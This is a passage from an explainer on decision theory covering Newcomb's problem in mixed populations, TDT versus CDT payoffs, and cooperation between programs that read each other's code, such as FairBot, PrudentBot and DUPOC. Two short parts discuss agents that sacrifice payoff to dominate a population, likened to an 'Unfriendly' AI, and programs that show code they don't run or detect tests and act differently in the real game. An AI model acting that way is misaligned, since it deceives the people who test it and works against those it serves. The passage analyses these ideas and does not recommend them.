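At Christiano's suggestion, Fallenstein then proved that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory on a fair problem if modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Modal UDT can copy the rival's action, and fairness ensures that it will get the same outcome. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff also found that a strong enough statement about the consistency of arithmetic can serve as the added axioms, so they don't need to describe the problem. How strong the statement must be still depends on the problem.

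Patrick LaVictoire showed that this optimality doesn't extend to worlds where the outcome depends on what is provable about an agent instead of on what it does. Suppose one world gives a good outcome only if it is provable in arithmetic that the agent takes action *a*, and another only if it is provable that the agent doesn't. A program that always takes *a* succeeds in the first world, and a program that never takes *a* succeeds in the second, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the theory would have to act the same way in both worlds. Proving in arithmetic that it acts differently would therefore prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that this can't be proved in arithmetic unless arithmetic is inconsistent. The optimality theorem also doesn't cover games between several agents, such as a prisoner's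 dilemma in which each program tries to prove what the other will do.

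## 2012: Newcomb's problem in a mixed population

Later in May 2012, drnickbone changed the rules of the modified Newcomb's problem so that they no longer mention TDT. You could dismiss the earlier version as unfair to TDT, since Omega always simulates a TDT agent. In the new version, Omega draws an agent at random from a population of several kinds, simulates that agent in this same problem, and puts the million in your box B if the simulated agent takes only box B. Omega doesn't tell you which agent it drew. Every player faces the same rules and the same odds, but the CDT agents still win more money.

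### What each agent gains

Suppose that a share q of the population runs TDT and the rest run CDT, that the TDT agents are all linked, and that Omega makes a fresh draw for each player. The CDT agents take both boxes. If the TDT agents one-box, your box B is full whenever Omega draws a TDT agent, which happens with probability q. The expected payoffs are:

- TDT agent: qB
- CDT agent: qB + A

If the TDT agents two-box, every simulated agent two-boxes, so box B is always empty and everyone gets A. If the TDT agents one-box instead, each of them gains qB − A on average, and each CDT agent gains qB.

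| TDT share q | TDT agents' move | TDT payoff | CDT payoff | TDT gain | CDT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.002 | One-box | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.01 | One-box | $10,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | One-box | $100,000 | $101,000 | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | One-box | $500,000 | $501,000 | $499,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.99 | One-box | $990,000 | $991,000 | $989,000 | $990,000 |

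These payoffs have the same structure as those in Dai's blind prisoner's dilemma, but with different sums. If A is 1 and B is 5, a TDT agent gets 5q and a CDT agent gets 1 + 5q, as in that game. The simulated agent takes the opponent's place but receives no payoff.

With the usual sums, TDT and CDT agents gain almost the same amount when TDT agents one-box, unless TDT agents are very rare. The gains are much less equal if box A holds a larger sum. If A is $400,000 and q is 0.5, a TDT agent gets $500,000 by one-boxing and a CDT agent gets $900,000 by two-boxing. Each would get $400,000 if all the TDT agents two-boxed, so the TDT agent gains $100,000 and the CDT agent gains $500,000.

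One commenter considered the case in which Omega is equally likely to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The commenter was troubled that CDT agents benefit from the TDT agents' rationality, but correctly added that a TDT agent can't do better by two-boxing and would only make the CDT agents do worse. The commenter gave the TDT agent's payoff as $500,500, but it should be $500,000. A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives the correct TDT payoff but lists the CDT agent's as $500,500 instead of $501,000.

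If Omega told everyone which kind of agent it had drawn, TDT agents would take both boxes whenever it had drawn a CDT agent. They would then average 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500.

The CDT agent's $501,000 also appears in an older argument for two-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor looks at a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other. Pollock assumes that half of people carry each version and that the gene doesn't affect the choice of someone who has thought the problem through. A rational two-boxer then averages $501,000. Neal is a two-boxer too, but objects that someone who expects $501,000 from two-boxing isn't facing Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect to leave with about $1,000. By that standard, the CDT agents in a half-and-half population aren't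 facing Newcomb's problem either, because their boxes are full half the time whatever they do.

### One agent or the whole algorithm

Whether a TDT agent would gain by two-boxing depends on which other agents would do the same. If a single real agent took both boxes while its copies, including any that Omega simulates, still took one, it would get qB + A, a gain of $1,000. But agents whose decisions are linked can't deviate alone. Strategy S, which two-boxes only with proof that Omega simulated somebody else, doesn't let them choose differently here, because Omega doesn't reveal whom it drew to simulate.

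If the algorithm's output changes, every TDT agent goes from qB to A. They gain from this only when qB is less than A, so the threshold is:

q = A/B = 0.001

drnickbone gave roughly this condition in 2012. At q = 0.0005, one-boxing would earn a TDT agent $500 on average and two-boxing earns it $1,000. TDT recommends two-boxing here, so it doesn't need to be overruled or modified. A TDT agent can therefore gain by two-boxing, but only when fewer than one agent in a thousand is linked to it.

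The threshold changes little if Omega makes mistakes. Suppose that it reads the simulated agent's choice correctly with probability p. If everyone two-boxes, your box is full with probability 1 − p. One-boxing by the TDT agents adds q(2p − 1) to that probability, so it is worthwhile when:

q > A / ((2p − 1)B)

At p = 0.9, the threshold for q is 0.00125. If everyone runs TDT, q is 1 and the condition becomes p > 1/2 + A/(2B), as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If Omega is accurate and announces which kind of agent it drew, there is no threshold. TDT agents one-box whenever it announces a TDT agent, however rare they are, because one-boxing then gets them $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

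Another commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* denied that CDT was outperforming TDT at all. In this commenter's view, CDT makes a mistake and happens to pay less for it than TDT does. The argument treats the two theories as players, each controlling half the population. With the sums corrected, each agent that follows your theory gets:

| | Other theory one-boxes | Other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
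| Your theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Your theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by $499,000 in both columns. CDT's usual argument has the same form, since two-boxing is better by $1,000 whether box B is full or empty. The two arguments are compatible because CDT's is about the acts of a single agent when the contents of its box are fixed, while the argument from the columns is about the policies of half a population when the contents depend partly on the policy. If all the CDT agents one-boxed, each would get $1,000,000 instead of $501,000, so they lose as a group by two-boxing, although no single CDT agent loses by its own choice to two-box.

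### Separate groups of TDT agents

An intermediate case is a group of TDT agents who are linked to each other but not to the remaining TDT agents. If the group makes up a share d of the population and two-boxes while the other TDT agents one-box, each member's payoff changes from qB to (q − d)B + A. Members gain when dB is less than A, so the threshold for d is also A/B.

For example, let q be 0.5 and d be 0.0005. If the group two-boxes, its members get $500,500 instead of $500,000. Everyone else loses $500, since Omega now has a slightly smaller chance of drawing a one-boxer. The group's members gain half of what a single deviating agent would, because their two-boxing also makes their own boxes slightly less likely to be full.

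The gain from two-boxing, A − dB, doesn't depend on what anyone outside the group does. If every TDT agent belongs to a separate group this small, they all two-box and get $1,000 each. A commenter made a similar point, arguing that if there are enough possible agents, the best move for each individual version of TDT is to two-box. This is true if the versions really are separate. Here is what happens when half the population runs TDT and splits into equal groups:

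| Number of groups | Share of each group | Gain to a group from one-boxing | Payoff per TDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $499,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | $49,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | 0.005 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| 400 | 0.00125 | $250 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | −$500 | $1,000 |

The TDT agents can split into hundreds of groups without losing anything. Once there are more than 500 groups, each one prefers to two-box, and the payoff drops from $500,000 to $1,000. Yudkowsky's remark about small groups suggests a way to avoid this loss, because groups that all two-box because they are small are linked by that reasoning. If so, they count as one group that makes up half the population, and they should one-box. But if their algorithms would reach their answers independently, TDT gives them no way to recover the $500,000.

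### Random choices

It might seem that the TDT agents could collect some of the $1,000 in box A by two-boxing occasionally. Suppose that each one-boxes with probability x, using private dice. A TDT agent then gets:

qxB + (1 − x)A = A + x(qB − A)

This is linear in x, so it is highest at x = 1 above the threshold and at x = 0 below it. At q = 0.5 and x = 0.9, a TDT agent gets $450,100 and a CDT agent gets $451,000. The gap between them is $100 narrower than at x = 1, but each TDT agent gets $49,900 less.

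The result depends on Omega simulating only one agent for each player. Neal analyses an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs three imperfect simulations of the participant and predicts the majority choice. The participant then does best by one-boxing with a probability of about 0.99983 instead of 1, which raises its expected payoff by eight cents. A small chance of two-boxing hardly affects the prediction, because two of the three simulations have to two-box to change it, but the real participant collects an extra $1,000 every time it two-boxes.

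In a mixed population, even the eight-cent gain from randomising usually disappears. If Omega draws three agents independently and fills your box when at least two of them one-box, and TDT agents always one-box, the chance of a full box is 3q² − 2q³, where q is the proportion of TDT agents. Because CDT agents two-box, the vote is often close and one more two-boxer can change the result. The TDT agents therefore gain by randomising only if fewer than about one agent in 6,000 runs CDT. Otherwise they should all one-box if q is above 0.018 and all two-box if it is below. This threshold is about eighteen times as high as with a single draw, because Omega seldom draws two TDT agents when they are rare.

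Neal believes that the benefit of randomising refutes the idea that a real participant and its simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. The benefit does show that they can act differently, but Neal's calculation assumes that they all use the same probability of one-boxing, and that shared probability is enough of a link for TDT.

### One prediction for everybody

If Omega sampled more and more agents and followed the majority, it would eventually fill everyone's box or nobody's. Neal calls this an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor estimates the share of one-boxers in the population and puts $1,000,000 in every box B if they are the majority.

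Linked TDT agents now one-box only if they make up more than half the population, whatever the sums in the boxes. At 51%, they one-box and get $1,000,000 each, while the CDT agents get $1,001,000 each. At 49%, one-boxing would gain them nothing, so they two-box and everyone gets $1,000. Under the single draw, one-boxing at 49% would have earned them $490,000 each on average.

The majority rule also makes it easier for small groups to defect. Suppose 60% of the population runs TDT, and a separately linked group of these agents, making up 5% of the population, two-boxes. The other 55% are still a one-boxing majority, so each member of the group gets $1,001,000 and nobody else loses anything. With a single draw, a group that large would have lost $49,000 per member.

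Neal uses the impersonal problem to argue for two-boxing. One-boxers usually ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart, but here two-boxers in any population always have $1,000 more than one-boxers. Even so, two-boxers expect to be poor. In Neal's version, participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R and consider both equally likely. Each participant takes their own choice as evidence of what the majority does. If R is 0.8, a one-boxer expects $800,000 and a two-boxer $201,000. Both are right on average, because most one-boxers belong to a population where most people one-box.

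For Neal, this correlation gives you no reason to one-box. Your choice resembles other people's because you share influences with them, such as genes or books, and you can't change those influences by choosing differently. A TDT agent can agree about such correlations, as it does when it decides to chew gum. It has a reason to one-box only if the others run its algorithm, and Neal's participants are people with a variety of decision rules. The impersonal problem is therefore a good case against one-boxing just because people's choices are generally similar, but linked agents still choose between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each.

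### Does TDT serve the whole population?

The commenter who recommended two-boxing for each version of TDT also suggested a defence of one-boxing, which is that TDT improves the result for a range of agents, and CDT agents happen to profit more than the others. The commenter thought that if TDT maximises the expected payoff across the whole population, it is still optimal in that respect.

One-boxing by the TDT agents does raise the average payoff. A share q of the population gains qB − A and a share 1 − q gains qB, so the average rises by:

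q(qB − A) + (1 − q)qB = q(B − A)

One-boxing by the TDT agents would raise the average payoff however few of them there are. But they two-box when q is below 0.001, so they aren't maximising the average. At q = 0.0005, one-boxing would raise the average from $1,000 to $1,499.50, but the TDT agents two-box because they would each lose $500 by one-boxing, while the CDT agents would each gain $500.

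Even above the threshold, the TDT agents receive only part of the total gain they create. Their share is (qB − A)/(B − A), slightly less than q. If they are a tenth of the population, they get about 9.9% of the gain and the CDT agents get the rest. TDT agents accept this because their own share is worth more than the $1,000 they each give up, and they would make the same choice if the CDT agents got nothing.

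An agent that did care about the average would one-box at every value of q. The defence therefore applies to a TDT agent with altruistic goals, but it doesn't follow from TDT.

### Should a CDT agent switch to TDT?

Suppose a population of N agents includes some one-boxing TDT agents, and a CDT agent in it can switch to TDT before Omega makes its draws. Switching costs the agent the $1,000 in box A. It also adds a one-boxer for Omega to draw, which raises the chance of a full box by 1/N. The agent gains when B/N is greater than A, that is, when N is less than B/A = 1,000.

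| Population N | Increase in the agent's expected winnings from box B | Net gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $100 | −$900 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | −$999 |

When an agent switches to one-boxing, all N agents get the same increase. In a population of a million, the agent that switches pays $1,000 to give everyone, including itself, an extra $1. Economists would call this a contribution to a public good. It creates $1,000,000 in total whatever the population size, but with more than a thousand agents, the contributor's share is less than the $1,000 it pays.

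If all the CDT agents switched together, each one's expected payoff would go from qB + A to B. This is a gain whenever they make up more than a thousandth of the population, and at q = 0.5 it is $499,000 each. So in a large population, almost any group of CDT agents would want to switch together, though none would want to switch alone. Once Omega has made its draws, a CDT agent has no reason to switch, whatever the population's size.

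There is also a way for CDT agents to one-box without switching. When Omega always simulated a TDT agent, they could be sure that they weren't in the simulation, but now Omega may have drawn one of them. Neal considers an ordinary Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts so well that the participant can't tell whether it is real. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With even odds, one-boxing is better by:

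1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT recommends one-boxing here because the simulated choice has a causal effect on the real box. This depends on the simulated participant wanting the real one to have the money. If the simulated participant didn't care, CDT would recommend two-boxing as usual. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since their thoughts are nearly identical and neither can be sure which one it is.

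In a mixed population, the simulated agent usually fills a stranger's box. Suppose that each of N agents plays once, so that Omega simulates each agent once on average. A CDT agent that can't tell whether it is real should again put the odds at one half. If it is a simulation, there is only a 1/N chance that the box belongs to its real self. If that is the only person it cares about, one-boxing is better when:

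1/2 × B/N > 1/2 × A

N must again be less than 1,000. A CDT agent that cared about strangers as much as itself would one-box in a population of any size, but Neal's reason for caring about your real self doesn't apply to strangers. The payoffs in the earlier tables therefore apply to large populations of selfish agents, or to CDT agents that know they are real.

### When the TDT agents come out ahead

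So far, Omega has been equally likely to draw a TDT agent for every player. In terms of assortment, the difference between a TDT agent's chance and a CDT agent's chance of getting a TDT agent, r has been zero. If r is positive, a TDT agent finds box B full more often than a CDT agent does, and its lead is:

rB − A

TDT agents therefore come out ahead when r is greater than A/B, or 0.001. One way to produce assortment is for Omega to simulate the player itself with probability r and otherwise draw at random. At q = 0.5, the payoffs are:

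| Assortment r | TDT payoff | CDT payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 |
| 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, Omega always simulates the player, so this is the original Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. CDT agents do better only if Omega almost never simulates the player. If it does so in one game out of a hundred, TDT agents lead by $9,000.

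A fallible predictor that judges the player directly also fits the formula. If it is right with probability p, a TDT agent's box is full with probability p and a CDT agent's with probability 1 − p, so r is 2p − 1. Topper's simulation with transparent boxes used this kind of predictor with 99% accuracy, so r was 0.98. FDT agents led by slightly more than the formula gives, because they could see when box B was empty and take the money in box A. Topper also tried six runs with random sums and random accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT took over quickly in three of them, where the lowest accuracy was 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate or the sums are too close, FDT agents also two-box and get the same payoff as CDT agents.

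Assortment can also arise without anybody examining the player. Imagine two towns of equal size, one with 80% one-boxers and the other with 20%, where Omega simulates a random resident of your own town. The average payoffs are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Town with 80% one-boxers | $800,000 | $801,000 |
| Town with 20% one-boxers | $200,000 | $201,000 |
| Both towns together | $680,000 | $321,000 |

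Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each town but $359,000 behind overall, because most of them live in the poorer town. Neal describes a similar pattern with pairs of embezzlers, each of whom can cooperate by leaving in place a $1,000,000 payment to the other, or defect by canceling it and taking $1,000. Cooperators end up $1,000 worse off on average if the pairs form at random, but they can do better on average if the pairs form within groups that differ in how cooperative they are. Neal still recommends defecting, since nobody can choose their group.

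This matters for a CDT agent considering a switch to TDT. In the towns, the agent keeps its old neighbours when it switches, so in a large town it just loses $1,000. If Omega instead simulates the player with probability r, switching raises the agent's own chance of a full box by at least r. Switching is then worthwhile in a population of any size, as long as r is above 0.001 and the agent switches before Omega runs the simulation. One-boxers do better on average in both arrangements, but only the chance that Omega will simulate the agent itself gives a CDT agent a selfish reason to switch.

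### Two-boxing to hold CDT agents back

drnickbone also considered whether TDT agents should two-box simply to stop CDT agents from getting ahead. A TDT agent might reason that if TDT beats its rivals wherever it can, and at least matches them everywhere else, TDT will soon dominate the population and this will serve the agent's goals in the long run. drnickbone jokingly called this "TDT uber alles", didn't know what to think of it, and said that it sounded like a rather "Unfriendly" AI, which is LessWrong's term for one that would be dangerous to humans.

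Two-boxing would eliminate the CDT agents' $1,000 lead, but at q = 0.5 it would cost each TDT agent $499,000. Each CDT agent would lose $500,000, and everyone would end up with $1,000. The cost is lower when TDT agents are rare. At q = 0.002, each would give up $1,000 to eliminate the same lead.

Two-boxing also wouldn't help TDT to dominate. Equal payoffs keep the two kinds of agent at their current shares, so the TDT agents would need some other problem, such as the ordinary Newcomb's problem, to increase theirs. One-boxing would shrink their share only slowly. If winnings turned into offspring, a CDT agent at q = 0.5 would have only 0.2% more children than a TDT agent. The TDT share would take about 700 generations to fall from a half to the threshold of 0.001, compared with four generations to fall below the threshold in Dai's game. During those 700 generations, two-boxing makes sense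 for an agent that cares only about its share of the population, but one that wants money or many descendants does far better by one-boxing.

A commenter replied that TDT agents could match the CDT agents' winnings if they wanted to, and that this was enough to undermine the problem as a criticism of TDT. Under TDT, an agent should already two-box if it correctly predicts that holding back a competitor will be worth more to it than the money it gives up. Otherwise it should take the larger sum, even if this helps somebody else more. This is a good answer for agents that want money, since they lose none by being $1,000 behind a CDT agent.

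The TDT agents have to give up so much because a simulated agent doesn't know whose box it is filling. If Omega told it what kind of agent the real player was, it could one-box for TDT agents and two-box for CDT agents. The TDT agents would still get qB each, and the CDT agents would get only A.

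## 2012 to 2022: agents that can read each other's code

In the blind games, CDT agents come out ahead because a TDT agent has to make the same move against everyone. If the players can see what kind of agent they are facing, TDT agents come out ahead because they can cooperate with each other and defect against CDT agents.

### When types are visible

Dai's payoffs are again 6, 5, 1 and 0, agents are paired at random, and a share q of them are linked TDT agents. A TDT agent now gets 5 against another TDT agent and 1 against a CDT agent, so it averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. A CDT agent gets 1 in every game, because nobody cooperates with it.

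| TDT share q | TDT, blind | CDT, blind | TDT, visible | CDT, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.95 | 4.96 | 1 |

At q = 0.5, TDT agents get 3 and CDT agents get 1. When agents can see each other's types, each TDT agent gains only 0.5, because it saves only the point it used to give up against CDT agents, while each CDT agent loses 2.5. Cooperation among TDT agents now adds 4q to each of their payoffs and nothing to anyone else's. The threshold of 0.2 also disappears, since a TDT agent that can recognize another TDT agent should cooperate with it however rare TDT agents are.

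A CDT agent in a large population would now gain 4q points by switching to TDT before the games begin, whereas in the blind game it would lose one point. If agents with more points have more offspring, a population that starts with 1% TDT agents has a TDT majority by generation 30.

The TDT agents can come out ahead without seeing types in every game. Suppose q is above 0.2, and both players can see types in a share v of the games while neither can in the rest. TDT agents lead by 4q in the first group and trail by 1 in the second, so they are ahead overall when v is greater than 1/(1 + 4q). At q = 0.5, this means types must be visible in more than a third of the games.

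Recognizing each other helped TDT agents less in orthonormal's three-player game, where two of them couldn't help each other without also helping a DefectBot. This problem doesn't arise with two players.

### Comparing texts

All of this assumes that agents can recognise each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a very simple way to do this. Two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's text. Since a program's instructions are stored as text, one program can compare another with itself. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects.

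If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one person submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program defects, and the person who deviated gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. With Dai's payoffs, that is 1, compared with 5 for mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by submitting a different program. This program is the two-player version of CliqueBot.

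Program equilibria can be uncooperative or even unfair. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it to by punishing it. In Dai's game that minimum is 1, so there is an equilibrium in which your program always cooperates and the other cooperates 30% of the time, giving you an average of 1.5 and the other player 5.7. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

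Text comparison is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues expected a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques. You could give each program a list of approved texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to cooperate with.

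### A version of TDT for a tournament

In 2012 orthonormal tried to write TDT as a program that could play against other programs in a tournament. For each move, the first version predicted how the opponent would respond to a program that always made that move. It then chose the move with the best result. This version one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if Omega is a good enough predictor, because Omega fills the box for a program that always one-boxes.

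But this version defects against itself. It defects against a program that always cooperates, to get 6 instead of 5, and against a program that always defects. It therefore predicts a payoff of 0 if it cooperates with its copy and 1 if it defects.

The second version chooses among rules instead of single moves. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's predicted move, or do the opposite of it. The program computes how its opponent would respond to each rule and picks the rule with the best result. It then checks that the opponent will respond to the program itself as it would to that rule. If not, the program plays an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

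Against a copy of itself, a program does best by matching the move it predicts the copy will make. Like Omega, it then rewards cooperation that it predicts, so the copy cooperates. Predicting the copy's move looks circular, because each program cooperates only if it can establish that the other will. orthonormal resolved this with a theorem from mathematical logic, which also applies to much simpler programs.

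This version of TDT has trouble when there are several possible deals. One commenter imagined an opponent that would cooperate 99% of the time if you always cooperated. With Dai's payoffs, you would get 4.95 and it would get 5.01, while refusing would leave you both with 1. orthonormal's program would refuse this deal if the opponent would have cooperated fully when it had no better option. Two programs that preferred different deals could therefore end up with no deal.

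### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot then cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which might seem to leave them waiting for each other forever or defecting.

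The formula □φ means "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem says that if a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove φ.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
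2. Putting these together, if there are proofs of both A and B, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" gives you a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Arithmetic can prove everything up to this point from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove A ∧ B.
6. Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

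Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The fifth step feels like cheating, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why it works. The argument starts with the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, the agents will cooperate". A proof of the sentence would give you a proof of cooperation, and the agents cooperate when they find such a proof, so the sentence is true. This argument is itself a proof of the sentence, so the agents do cooperate. The sentence refers to itself once, which avoids an endless chain of each program reasoning about the other's reasoning.

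The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the same argument now produces a proof of defection, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's.

### Playing against simpler programs

DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof that it will and defects, and both get 1. Against CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, FairBot finds a proof and cooperates. It gets 5, but defecting would have earned it 6.

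Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They compare it to staying friendly with a cold virus because the virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent will defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and PrudentBot pass both.

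For the second test, PrudentBot also needs the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would fail to cooperate even with itself.

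With Dai's payoffs, each program gets the following:

| | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against an identical copy | Against a rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

FairBots cooperate with CooperateBots, so they can score lower than CDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose that a share f of the agents are FairBots, a share u are CooperateBots and the rest are CDT agents. A FairBot's average payoff exceeds a CDT agent's by 4f − u, so FairBots do worse if there are more than four CooperateBots for every FairBot. With 10% FairBots and 50% CooperateBots, a FairBot averages 3.4 and a CDT agent 3.5. If PrudentBots replace the FairBots, they average 3.9, and their lead over CDT agents is 4f regardless of the number of CooperateBots. PrudentBot is closer to a TDT agent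 than FairBot is, because both PrudentBot and TDT agents defect against opponents that cooperate unconditionally.

PrudentBot still isn't the best program against every possible opponent. It would do badly against a program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such a program to arise naturally, but they found no formal definition of optimality that excludes it.

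### When the search has a limit

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore study a version of FairBot called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs of up to k characters. They show that two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect.

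If k is too small, the proof doesn't fit and the program uses its default. DUPOC then defects against agents that would have cooperated. The opposite program, CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", makes a worse mistake. With a limit of ten characters, it can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0.

A complete search also takes exponentially longer as the limit rises. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter, so a program that tries the right proof first could finish almost immediately. But the program still has to find a proof about the opponent's code. If that code is too complicated to analyse, DUPOC defects even if the opponent was going to cooperate. An agent in a population of DUPOCs therefore needs to be easy to analyse as well as cooperative.

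What DUPOC does against CUPOD was still an open question in 2022. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so with Dai's payoffs DUPOC gets 6 and CUPOD gets 0. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped. In the paper's proof system, swapping the two actions throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs must therefore make opposite moves, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, because no opponent can exploit it.

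### A player that can simulate the other

A program could run its opponent's code to see what it does, instead of searching for a proof. If both programs do this naively, neither finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows a way for simulating programs to cooperate, and argues that it needs less computation than searching for proofs.

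In Dai's unsolved case from 2009, only the second of two UDT-like agents can simulate the other. This removes the link between their choices, and both defect.

One commenter objected that the first agent's move might depend on the second's, in which case a simulation wouldn't give a simple answer. Dai replied that the stronger agent could keep simulating until the weaker one ran out of time and had to choose. The commenter also thought exact simulation was a bad approach, since you can often prove general facts about a program without running it. Another commenter asked how the weaker agent could predict the stronger one. The weaker agent can't simulate the stronger one, but it may still be able to work out that any agent in that position would defect.

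FairBot cooperates exactly when it is certain that the other player will cooperate. Suppose the second agent in this case behaved similarly, by simulating the first agent and copying its move. The first agent would then get 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it would cooperate if it knew about the rule, even if it followed CDT. Dai's second agent has the same information, but it takes the simulated move as given and picks the best reply, which is always to defect.

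This doesn't fully solve Dai's problem. The second agent has to adopt the copying rule and stick to it after learning that the first will cooperate, even though defecting would then earn it an extra point. The first agent also has to verify the rule without simulating the second. A short, simple rule would make that much easier.

### Mimics

An agent that can't read code might instead rely on a signal, like the mutants in Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Robson called their signal a "secret handshake", and Dai's payoffs show how mimics defeat it.

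Suppose that a share h of the population gives the signal and cooperates with anyone who returns it, a share m gives the signal but always defects, and the rest defect without signalling. The averages are:

- Handshaker: 1 + 4h − m
- Mimic: 1 + 5h
- Ordinary defector: 1

If half the agents are handshakers and a tenth are mimics, handshakers average 2.9, mimics 3.5 and ordinary defectors 1. Once the ordinary defectors are gone, handshakers average 5h and mimics 1 + 5h, the same as TDT and CDT agents in the blind game, because everyone gives the signal and it no longer distinguishes handshakers from mimics.

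Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999) studies the cycles that follow when new handshakes replace old ones. In its model, sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average.

Reading code is a better defence for both FairBots and CliqueBots. A mimic can copy most of a FairBot's code, but if it defects, there is no proof that it cooperates. The mimic can fool a FairBot only by showing code that it doesn't run. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial.

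Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this weakness. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move the player likes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Testing a program before the game doesn't help if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

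### Cooperating with a copy and cooperating with a program you can read

That theorem doesn't rule out the TDT agents' cooperation in the blind game, because it concerns a deviation by one player, and linked agents change their moves together.

Cooperation based on similarity depends on that link and doesn't require players to see each other's code. Players that do read each other's code can cooperate even when they differ. For example, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different formal proof systems.

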